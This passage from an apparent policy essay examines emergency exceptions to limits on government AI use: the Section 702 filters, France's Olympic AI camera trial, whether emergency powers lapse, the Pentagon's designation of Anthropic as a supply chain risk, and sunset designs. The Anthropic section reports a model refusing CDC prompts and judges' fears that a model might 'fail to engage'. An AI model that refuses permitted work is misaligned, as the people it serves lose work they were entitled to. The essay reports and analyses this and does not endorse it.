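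Secrecy makes this choice harder. In the same March ruling that extended the programme, the court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals and records. The government had to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September but had not done so by late October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Meanwhile, officials were telling Congress that the FBI followed the rules in about 99% of its searches of Americans' data. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reports that analysts didn't log the filtered searches as searches, so auditors could not check them. The 99% figure may be accurate for logged searches, but it would not cover the filtered ones.

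### The Olympic cameras

France's authorization of AI video surveillance is the closest of these cases to the exceptions that the survival argument would create, because it allowed the use of AI whose reliability was in doubt. Some French towns and transport companies were already running such software on their camera footage without a clear legal basis. The law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics gave them a legal basis, as an experiment.

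The software could watch live footage for eight kinds of event, including abandoned objects, weapons, fires, overcrowding and people who had fallen. It alerted an operator, who decided what to do. The law banned facial recognition and every other use of biometric data. The prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use for no more than a month at a time, but could renew the authorisation. *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), from the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld the scheme with reservations about how officials could interpret it.

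The experiment was to end on 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games. The Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025), a review by the upper house's law committee, counts 47 deployments, with about 800 cameras, at about thirty events, including concerts, Christmas markets and the Cannes film festival. The software was fairly good at detecting people in forbidden areas, traffic moving the wrong way and overcrowding. It was uneven at detecting abandoned objects and weapons, and very poor at detecting fires and people on the ground. Its alerts led to eight interventions, seven of them by the national railway. During the Games, so many police were on the streets that the software added little. The experiment cost about €0.9 million, or some €110,000 per intervention, though an alert can be useful even if the operator checks the screen and finds nothing wrong.

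The senators thought these results were too limited to justify either making the software permanent or abandoning it. They recommended a longer experiment with stronger safeguards and longer deployments in clearly defined places outside major events. All four services that had used the software, including the Paris police, wanted to keep it or at least continue the trial.

The senators' position was defensible because the trial had been short, it had really tested the software, and an independent committee had found no threat to civil liberties. But by their reasoning, good results would justify making the experiment permanent and unclear results would justify extending it, so only clearly bad results could have ended it. A short trial that measures eight different things seldom produces clearly bad results.

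Parliament first tried to extend the experiment through a bill on transport security. The constitutional judges struck out the extension on 24 April 2025 because it had no connection with the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) notes in a submission to them about another law. The power had expired a few weeks earlier and was not restored for almost a year.

The 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps gave the government a second chance. *JO 2030 : La loi olympique définitivement adoptée par le Parlement*, from Public Sénat, reports that the law for those Games reopened the experiment. The law dates from 20 March 2026 and allowed the software until the end of 2027, more than two years before the Games would open. In a committee debate in the lower house, the Assemblée nationale, a supporter of the extension noted the gap but defended the date, arguing that an experiment should not go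 on forever.

The following week, the government presented a public order bill, known as RIPOST, that would extend the experiment to the end of 2030. The Paris police prefect, Patrice Faure, told senators that the software's results at the Olympics had been mixed but would improve as his staff fed it more data. He wanted it to spot illegal motorcycle racing and hoped to use it on crowds at demonstrations. In the Senate debate, Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie, who had led an earlier inquiry into the software, accused the government of making the experiment permanent in disguise. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called the software an indispensable aid for operators who face a wall of screens, according to Public Sénat.

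On 18 June, a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, adopted *Amendement n° CL318* by Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues (2026) to delete the extension, on the ground that evaluations had found the experiment ineffective. Another amendment in the Assemblée proposed restoring the extension, and the final law of 18 August includes it.

That law also widened the power. The police can now use the software in and around buildings and public places that face a particular risk, whether permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. Başhoruz (2026) reports in *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST* that the transport minister named the Gare du Nord in Paris, Marseille's main station and the airports. Each authorisation for such a site can last three months, and officials can renew it while the threat persists. A busy station is always a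 possible target, so they could probably keep renewing it for as long as the law lasts.

Attempts to extend the software's use have mostly failed. The Assemblée nationale passed a bill at first reading that would let shops use it against theft, but members of both houses kept that provision out of RIPOST. In January 2026 France's highest administrative court ruled against the city of Nice, which had been analysing its footage without a legal basis. The law still does not cover political demonstrations. Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026) found no sign that police had used the software at the large protests of 17 October. The ban on facial recognition also remains in place.

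The experiment was meant to last less than two years but will now end more than seven years after it began, and it has moved from events to buildings. However, the limits on how deeply the software may intrude haven't loosened. Fear of blame doesn't seem to have played much part in the public debate. Supporters mainly said that the trial had been too short, an argument that works at least as well for a system that performs badly as for one that performs well.

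### Powers that did end

In the article "Accommodating Emergencies" (2003) and the book *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule deny that there is a general ratchet. They argue that if every emergency left some loss of liberty behind, two centuries of wars would have made Americans much less free, and that this hasn't happened. They also think the theory lacks a good explanation for why politics would push in only one direction. People hurt by an emergency power can organise, vote and go to court, and a scandal can leave the government with less power than it had before the crisis.

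They add that a lasting power isn't necessarily bad, because a government may learn in a crisis that its old rule was foolish. If an army stops reviewing the same jammer twice during a war and nothing goes wrong, it has no reason to bring back the second review.

Their first argument is weaker than it looks, because liberty can grow for other reasons, such as the movements for women's suffrage and civil rights, even while emergencies take some of it away. A general rise in freedom also doesn't help the people affected by a particular power that never ended. But they are right that many emergency powers end. Presidents restored the right to challenge detention in court after the Civil War. American price controls and rationing mostly ended within two years of the end of the Second World War. Britain stopped detaining suspected enemy sympathisers without trial in May 1945. Most of the temporary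 powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 expired after two years, and the American national emergency over Covid-19 ended in April 2023.

British identity cards outlasted the emergency that justified them but were eventually abolished. Parliament introduced them in 1939 for wartime purposes such as rationing and conscription. Police still asked for them in ordinary encounters after the war, and in 1950 a motorist called Clarence Willcock refused to show his. He lost his case the next year, but the judges criticised the use of a wartime power for routine policing. A newly elected government abolished the cards in 1952, seven years after the war ended.

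These examples suggest that a power is more likely to end if it burdens most people and if the emergency has a recognisable end. Rationing inconvenienced everybody, and the war had a clear end. Counterterrorism powers mainly affect minorities, often in secret, and no terrorist movement can surrender on behalf of all the others. The pattern isn't reliable, though. The wartime internment of some 120,000 Japanese Americans burdened only a minority, and it still ended.

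It's difficult to say how often emergency powers become permanent, because people forget the ones that ended. Suppose a state takes ten emergency powers every year, and nine end within the year while the tenth never does. After forty years, forty permanent powers are in force, along with nine recent ones. A researcher who studied those 49 would find that more than 80% were permanent, although the state gives up nine in ten of the powers it takes. Most of the famous cases reach the literature through this kind of selection. Writers notice the Iranian emergency because the US president renews it every November, but they get no yearly reminder that sugar rationing ended.

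A comparison across countries can avoid some of this problem. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline while a state of emergency was in force. Because they counted emergencies whether or not the powers lasted, their result doesn't depend on which cases people remember.

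Still, this doesn't establish a ratchet. A war or an economic collapse can cause both the emergency and the decline, and a leader who already plans to weaken democracy may declare an emergency as a pretext. The study also measured the health of the whole political system, whereas the survival argument's fifth premise is about whether a particular rule comes back. A direct test would record every power when a government took it and track what happened to each one. The American record from the 1970s is a small example of what such a test might find. In 1976 the United States had four national emergencies in force, the oldest from 1933, and Congress passed a law that ended most of the powers based on them in 1978. The same law created the system of annual renewals under which the Iranian emergency has lasted for more than 45 years.

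### Would exceptions for AI last?

Much about military AI makes emergency exceptions more likely to become permanent. The wartime powers that ended did so because the wars ended. The rivalry Hegseth describes has no end date, so in this respect it is more like the campaign against terrorism than the Second World War. Secrecy also makes exceptions harder to reverse. Use of the filters in the Section 702 case went unaudited because nobody logged it, and a skipped test leaves even less evidence because it produces no results. A legislator can't ask the Pentagon to restore a standard if she doesn't know that officials have waived it.

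Losing testing staff makes an exception harder to reverse than most emergency laws. A parliament can restore a legal right in an afternoon. Hegseth could cut the Pentagon's test office quickly, but hiring and training new testers would take years, even if his successor ordered it on the first day. Until then, the old testing rule could be back in force with hardly anyone to carry it out.

Operations can also come to depend on the untested system. In the Maven example, one program examined as many objects as ten analysts. Suppose a headquarters fields such a program without full testing during a crisis and moves its ten analysts elsewhere. A year later, the testers ask to take the program out of use for a month. The commander must now find ten analysts or leave most of the pictures unexamined. Before the crisis, he could have waited for the test without losing anything. Skipping it has raised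 *d*, the danger of waiting in the break-even rule, so he can now truthfully say that testing is too dangerous.

The best reason to expect AI exceptions to end is that the systems are replaced so often. Britain's terrorism law could remain in force for years with few changes, but a military that wants the newest commercial models will replace each one within months. Each replacement gives officials a chance to run the test they skipped last time. The headquarters could keep using the old model while testers examine the new one, which solves the commander's problem. The June memorandum's annual review of the autonomous weapons directive offers another regular chance.

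Whether an exception ends when a model is replaced depends partly on what the exception covers. A waiver of a test for one version of a model ends with that version, but a waiver for a program or a whole class of systems applies to each new model without a new decision. Officials' habits also matter. Suppose a service replaces its model every six months and its officials waive the test again 90% of the time. After three years and six replacements, there is about an even chance that they have tested properly at least once. If they waive it 99% of the time, that chance is only 6%. Congress had several chances to end Section 702 before 2026 and renewed it every time.

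Militaries also have a reason to restore tests, because soldiers complain about weapons that fail them, as the Mark 14's crews did. Police forces mostly lack that reason, because passengers wrongly flagged by a camera program at a station may never find out.

A government that loosens its limits on using AI to watch people at home will probably keep the looser limits after the danger has passed. The evidence for this is fairly strong, because the Section 702 and Olympic camera cases involve the same kind of power, similar agencies and much the same politics. Even in those cases, courts and legislators have sometimes blocked or delayed the next step. The evidence from policing and surveillance law is only a rough guide to whether shortcuts in testing weapons will last. The lack of an end date, the secrecy and the lost staff are good reasons to worry that they will, but the short life of each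 model and the complaints of soldiers make it less likely. Nobody has followed enough of these shortcuts to say whether they usually last.

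## May a company refuse when a government pleads national security?

If a government waives or rewords its own limits on AI, the only written limit left on a particular use may be a clause in a supplier's contract. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted both clauses removed and, when Anthropic refused, barred the company's products from military work. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on what the Pentagon may do to a company that refuses its terms, beyond declining to buy from it. Neither court required Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms or the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic.

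### From a contract clause to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and a government version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the largely undisputed facts. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that the terms also allowed weapons development. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million with both limits in place.

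That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". (Hegseth's January strategy later required an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.) Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary who convenes the Barrier Removal Board, in emails that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

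On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, saw a contradiction in treating the same company as both a danger and a necessity. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since an army can depend on a part and also fear that it will fail. But according to the undisputed account of the meeting, Hegseth said nothing about Claude being unsafe or open to tampering.

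Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon. On 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language, writing that "we are very close here".

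### The exceptions to the ban

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, by about 1 September. Commanders could reportedly apply for an exemption if they had no workable substitute to use in a critical mission. The armed forces kept using Claude in the meantime, including in the war with Iran.

So in this dispute the exception for necessity applied to the ban, not to a safety rule. Such an exception makes sense, because removing software in the middle of a campaign could get people killed. But it weakens Hegseth's finding that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action, before Anthropic could answer the charge. If the armed forces could safely use Claude for another six months, they could probably have waited a few weeks for a reply. The Pentagon can answer that it wanted to stop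 contractors from building Claude into more systems. Lin found no urgency that justified skipping the hearing, but the appeals judges in Washington accepted that the government had needed to move fast.

The White House memorandum of June turned the episode into a standing rule. Its clause ending contracts with companies that keep defying its policies applies even if nobody has designated the company a risk, and exceptions last at most a year. Suppose an intelligence agency translates intercepted messages with a model whose maker keeps objecting to lawful uses. The agency's head can keep the model while staff find and test a replacement, but then has to let it go. (The limit means little if the head can simply sign the same exception again a year later.)

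This is stricter than the exceptions to most of the safety rules. An official who wants to keep a disfavoured supplier gets a one-year exception and has to report it, while the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon indefinitely. The termination clause is also probably easier to defend in court than the designation, because even Anthropic accepts that the government may stop buying. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), its lawyer argued at the appeal hearing in May that the Pentagon could just not buy the model. A company could still sue if it thought an agency had ended its contract to punish it for speaking out.

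### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. The statute at issue before Lin concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin provisionally blocked the designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that a company openly insisting on contract terms did not fit this definition, that Hegseth had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, and that the government had not given Anthropic a proper chance to respond before the designation.

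Much of Lin's reasoning concerns how little evidence the government produced. Its whole rationale was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also wrote that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government had appealed against Lin's March injunction, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that it would appeal against the August ruling too.

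The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April, three judges refused to suspend the designation while the case proceeded. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, they ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

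According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority relied on a statute covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas gave "manipulate" its plain meaning. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse some tasks, whatever its motives. The majority also let Hegseth break with Anthropic completely instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system, which would have been slow, costly and uncertain.

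In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only hostile or deceptive acts, like the words before it in the list. Similarly, a sign that bans "knives, guns or other implements" from an aircraft wouldn't normally apply to a spoon. The majority's reading does have odd results. National Law Review points out that a software company could count as a risk because it can cut off a customer for not paying, or because it sends out updates. The statute still requires a written finding that exclusion is necessary, but the official who writes it has wide discretion and, under this ruling, needn't suspect the supplier of anything.

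The two courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Katsas notes, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), that Anthropic had called for limits on AI for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the talks collapsed. The ultimatum of 24 February supports him, because Hegseth tied it to the contract term and made it before Amodei's public refusal. But Michael's memorandum lists the company's press campaign among the reasons for the designation, and Hegseth's first announcement barred defence contractors from using Claude even in their civilian business, which was unnecessary if he only wanted software that worked. Hegseth may well have had both motives.

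On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress had other threats in mind when it passed the law. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance.

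The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive, which is a small sample for a forecast. Until the court decides otherwise, the ban stands, and contractors who use Claude in Pentagon work risk breaching their contracts.

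### Could Anthropic switch off a weapon?

The government's best argument is that a supplier must not be able to stop a weapon in the middle of a war. In September 2022, for example, Ukraine asked Elon Musk to turn on his company's Starlink satellite internet near Crimea so that its naval drones could attack the Russian fleet. He refused, so a businessman decided whether the attack could go ahead.

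Musk could refuse that night because his company runs the Starlink network. Anthropic only delivers a model, which runs on systems that the Pentagon or its contractors control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had unrebutted evidence that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a deployed model. To change anything, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon tests before using. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

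A model could still refuse an order because of its training, and the D.C. Circuit majority relied on this danger. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Claude had already refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

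Lin and Katsas seem to have understood the technology differently. Lin described the two limits on Pentagon use as purely contractual and found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Katsas thought Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its terms through training. Both may be right if Lin meant the models already in service and Katsas meant the next model.

Even if Katsas is right, a contract for "all lawful uses" doesn't prevent unwanted refusals. Every company trains its models to refuse some things, and signing a contract doesn't remove that training. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The way to find unwanted refusals is to test each model, whoever made it, on the orders it would receive in battle. So the fear of a weapon that won't fire is a good argument for system verification, which the survival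 argument would justify cutting.

The Pentagon had better evidence for its complaint that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. Michael stated in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. That is his account, and Lin treated the remark as an offer of flexibility. But a commander with missiles on the way can't wait for a company's approval. Granting exceptions case by case also gives the company a part in operations, which a flat prohibition does not, because everyone knows the answer beforehand. The two sides could have avoided this by writing the exceptions into the contract, such as one for shooting down incoming missiles.

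In a second incident, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to press reports that Anthropic put in the record, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic tried to intervene. Still, an officer could reasonably wonder what would happen if the company objected next time.

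### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said its contract allows use for all lawful purposes but excludes mass domestic surveillance, and bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control.

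The clause on weapons is weaker than it sounds, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a human in the loop and the Pentagon can rewrite it. OpenAI also planned a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff, though he had just lost the business to OpenAI and was not a neutral judge. If the layer can block requests, OpenAI has more power over its model in use than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. That is odd if the Pentagon mainly feared a supplier's power to interfere.

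The Pentagon's approved list of frontier suppliers had only one company until May and now has eight. Their classified contracts aren't public, but Hegseth's strategy requires the "any lawful use" term, so all eight have presumably accepted some version of it.

The longer list of suppliers weakens both sides' arguments. A refusal by the armed forces' only supplier can leave them without a capability, but if they have eight suppliers, they can buy from another. One company's refusal is then much less likely to stop them, so it also protects the public less. If each of the eight has a 90% chance of refusing some dangerous use, and each decides independently, there is still a 57% chance that at least one will agree.

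A supplier whose model is much better than the rest keeps more of its bargaining power. In April, weeks after the designation, White House officials were talking with Amodei about how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun deploying it.

### Who should set the limits?

The argument about switches is also about democracy. Voters can remove a president who misuses force, and Congress can question his officials, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. If every supplier enforced its own view of a just war, the armed forces would have to follow different policies under different contracts, and some suppliers would have worse judgement than Anthropic.

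This objection is strong against a company that overrules wartime decisions, but weaker against one that states its terms before the sale, as Anthropic did. The Pentagon used Claude under the two limits for more than a year, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance during that time and didn't identify a supply chain risk until March 2026. Some people with military experience also disagree with Hegseth. Former civilian heads of the armed services and retired senior officers filed one of the briefs supporting Anthropic.

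Elections also work badly as a check on secret programmes. Voters can judge a war they see on the news but not a surveillance programme they have never heard of, and the programme's targets can't complain about it.

Anthropic's case against the word "lawful" is therefore strongest for surveillance. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to piece together one person's movements, purchases and friendships from data that the government can lawfully buy. A million such profiles would take a thousand analysts a year. Legislatures didn't have to ban profiling on that scale because nobody could afford it. A model that does the same work overnight removes that practical limit without any change in the law.

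A contract clause against mass surveillance is a fragile substitute for a law. Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so it would learn of a breach only from a leak or an admission. "Mass surveillance" also needs a definition, and a company has no more right than a ministry to decide in private how many Americans must be watched before the term applies.

On weapons, Amodei relied mainly on expertise, writing that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "edge cases, and failure modes". A maker knows things about its model that a buyer doesn't, and it normally has a reason to exaggerate what the product can do, so its warnings deserve attention. However, caution is part of Anthropic's reputation and may help it win other customers. A maker that understands its model also doesn't necessarily understand the weapon's sensors, its crew or the place where it will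 fly. And an objection based on reliability should end when the reliability improves. The natural way to settle a dispute about reliability is an independent test whose result could go against either side.

On the present facts, an unchecked state seems more dangerous than a company's veto in domestic surveillance, where the people harmed may never know and the company's limit does little to hinder the armed forces in battle. In combat, a veto could be more dangerous if the supplier has live control of a system that soldiers depend on, but Anthropic had no such control. A government that fears a veto should insist on running the model itself and keeping a second supplier. It can do both without demanding that the company allow every lawful use.

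Legislation would settle more of this than either court can. A statute would bind the Pentagon and all eight suppliers' models, and it would answer the complaint that nobody elected the people setting the limits. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would cover both of Anthropic's concerns by barring the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation. Senator Kelly's provision in the defence bill deals only with lethal force. The Vanguard USA mentions another Senate bill, on incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon. It could reveal more about failures but wouldn't decide which uses to forbid.

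Even a good statute wouldn't settle the whole dispute. Congress can't list every task at which next year's model will be unreliable, so makers will still need to be able to warn against some uses without being punished for it. Henderson wrote that a contractor now has a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Congress could remove that threat by amending the 2018 act to require evidence of hostile or deceptive conduct before a designation. The Pentagon could still drop a supplier whose terms it disliked, but it couldn't use this act to punish the supplier for those terms.

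## How can an exception be limited so that it ends?

A government can most easily limit an exception when it grants it, before staff, suppliers and operations come to depend on it. Two designs for doing so come from law professors writing after the attacks of September 2001, a third from American medicines law and a fourth from the Pentagon's memorandum on drone defences.

### Making each renewal harder

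Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, proposes that a state of emergency should need more votes the longer it lasts:

1. The government may act alone for one week, or for two if the legislature isn't sitting.
2. A simple majority can then keep the emergency going for two or three months.
3. The next two months require 60% of the votes and the two after that 70%. Every later extension requires 80%.

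So after six or seven months, a little over a fifth of the legislators can end the emergency. Ackerman expects a president to use the powers more gently from the start because he will soon need his opponents' votes. The plan also stops a government from letting its powers lapse for a day and starting again at a simple majority. Once an emergency expires, the vote needed for a new one comes down by the same two-month steps.

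The American Patriot Act suggests how much this might matter. The House of Representatives passed it in October 2001 with 84% of the votes cast. In December 2005, a bill that made most of its expiring sections permanent got 59%, which would have failed at Ackerman's 60% step. (Some members might have voted differently under a different rule.)

The opposition has to know what the government is doing before it can vote sensibly. Ackerman would give it most of the seats on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents. The committees would report before each vote, in secret session if necessary.

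Governments can get around such a rule by using another law. South Africa's constitution requires a 60% vote for the second and later extensions of a state of emergency. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government declared a "state of disaster" under a different statute, and a minister extended it for two years without needing a vote. A ministry might likewise avoid a strict waiver process for AI by calling its system a prototype.

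Ackerman designed his scheme for occasional terrorist attacks, which he doesn't think threaten the survival of Western democracies. He doubts that any legal structure would hold up under years of continuous attack. In a long war, a fifth of the legislature could end an exception that soldiers still needed. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) object more broadly to talk of leaving the constitution behind in times of danger. No legislature can vote every two months on each of the Pentagon's 378 AI projects, but it could vote on a whole class of exceptions and leave single cases to officials.

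Under an ordinary sunset clause, a simple majority can renew the exception, and it is uncertain whether the renewal vote leads to a real review. The evidence is mostly individual cases, such as those in the account of the ratchet. Ackerman adds Israel, where a simple majority can renew the state of emergency for up to a year at a time, and where one had been in force since the country was founded.

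Australia's record is more mixed. In 2003 its parliament let the domestic intelligence agency seek warrants to detain people for questioning about terrorism, and set the power to expire after three years. The deadline prompted a review by a parliamentary committee, and in 2006 Parliament tightened some safeguards but renewed the power for ten years. The agency never used the detention warrants, yet Parliament took until 2020 to abolish them because nobody had said in advance what result would count against them.

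### Breaking the rule openly

Oren Gross doubts that a state can keep emergencies separate from normal times, so in "Chaos and Rules" he instead proposes leaving the rule as it is. An official who believes that only breaking the rule can prevent a catastrophe may break it, provided she admits it publicly. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to approve what she did or hold her to account. Gross thinks officials will hesitate because they can't know beforehand what the public will decide.

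The attraction of letting officials act outside the law is that no exception is written into it, so there is nothing to renew. Ackerman objects that officials who have come to treat lawlessness as a virtue may stir up more fear and keep ruling that way.

Gross's model also depends on officials confessing, and the captains who secretly deactivated the Mark 14's magnetic exploder didn't confess. The penalty is doubtful too, because an official who breaks a department's own testing rule mainly risks the displeasure of superiors, and Hegseth has told his officials to hurry. The model is better suited to a rare emergency that no rule-maker foresaw than to a steady flow of software.

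### Medicines approved on weaker evidence

American law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise an unapproved medicine in an emergency. The FDA needs only a reasonable belief that the medicine "may be effective" and that its benefits outweigh its risks, but there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. On 28 March 2020 the FDA used this power to authorise hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs that President Trump had promoted as treatments for Covid-19.

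The FDA's authorisation letter (2020) covered only drugs from the national stockpile, prescribed to adults and heavier adolescents in hospital who couldn't join a clinical trial. The letter, which the chief scientist signed, specified the disease, waived the rules on good manufacturing practice and required hospitals to keep records and report adverse events. The authorisation had no fixed end date and would last until the health secretary ended the emergency declaration or the FDA revoked it.

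The FDA did revoke it, 79 days later. The FDA's revocation memorandum (2020) explains that the early evidence had included a French survey of 20 patients and a report comparing 100 patients in China with an unspecified control group. Britain's RECOVERY trial then provided better evidence. Of the 1,542 patients randomly assigned to hydroxychloroquine, 25.7% died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of the 3,132 who got only usual care. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out any substantial reduction in deaths.

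The compulsory reports contributed very little. By late May the stockpile had sent about 2.4 million courses of hydroxychloroquine to state and local authorities, while hospitals had reported outcomes for 1,763 patients. It is unknown how many of the courses had reached patients. The reports also had no comparison group, and 42% of them didn't record the patient's sex. FDA staff found 109 cases of serious heart problems among people who had taken either drug for Covid-19, but they couldn't calculate a rate because they didn't know how many people had taken the drugs.

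The conditions didn't cover everyone, either. The Congressional Research Service (2020) notes that doctors could also prescribe approved versions of the drugs through ordinary pharmacies.

Having a named official did not guarantee independence either. The FDA addressed its authorisation to Rick Bright, the head of the agency that had requested it. Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020) reports that he objected to doses imported from factories in India and Pakistan that the FDA had not inspected, and that the government transferred him to another agency. The FDA says it sampled and tested the imports. According to The Nation Thailand's *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020), critics accused the FDA of putting politics ahead of science.

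Even so, the authorisation ended before the emergency that had prompted it, unlike most of the emergency powers in the last few sections. It ended because the law required the drugs to keep meeting a standard, and because researchers outside the US government ran the missing test.

### Counting delay as a risk

Unlike medicines law, which guards against approving too early, the Pentagon's drone-defence memorandum of September 2026 guards against approving too late. Its instruction to treat delay as an operational risk has some basis. Breaking Defense (2026) reports 230 drone incursions over American military installations in the year to September 2024 and about 420 in the following year. A redacted advisory from the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon's own lists were inconsistent about which sites count as "covered", the legal category for protection against drones.

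According to ExecutiveGov, the instruction has commanders compare the risk of delay with the risk of using the system. In the notation of the break-even rule, officials have to consider both *d* × *L* and *h*, which is better than considering only one. The Pentagon task force that coordinates drone defences had already adopted standard guidelines in March for the tests on which interim approvals depend (DefenseScoop, 2026). According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, the task force will also keep a shared store of hazard assessments and approved safety measures.

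Vincent writes that in the version of 5 November, Hegseth tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Approvals that come too early leave no matching record of a "risk of action", so after a year the task force could have much more evidence of harm from caution than of harm from haste.

The November version also no longer includes a deputy general counsel to help coordinate reviews before fielding. This change may be only administrative, since the Pentagon's general counsel still receives the completed legal reviews. But they now arrive through the legal adviser of the task force, which is responsible for getting drone defences out quickly.

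The other weakness is that an interim approval doesn't need an end date. According to the Pentagon release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, approvals may be "interim, conditional, or time-bound", so an official can attach a condition instead of a date. If nobody then finishes the longer paperwork, the operators have little reason to complain because they already have what they wanted.

### Terms for an AI exception

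The memorandum gives every barrier to approval an owner, a deadline and a route for appeals. A skipped test needs at least as much. Drawing on all four designs, an exception for an AI system should state:

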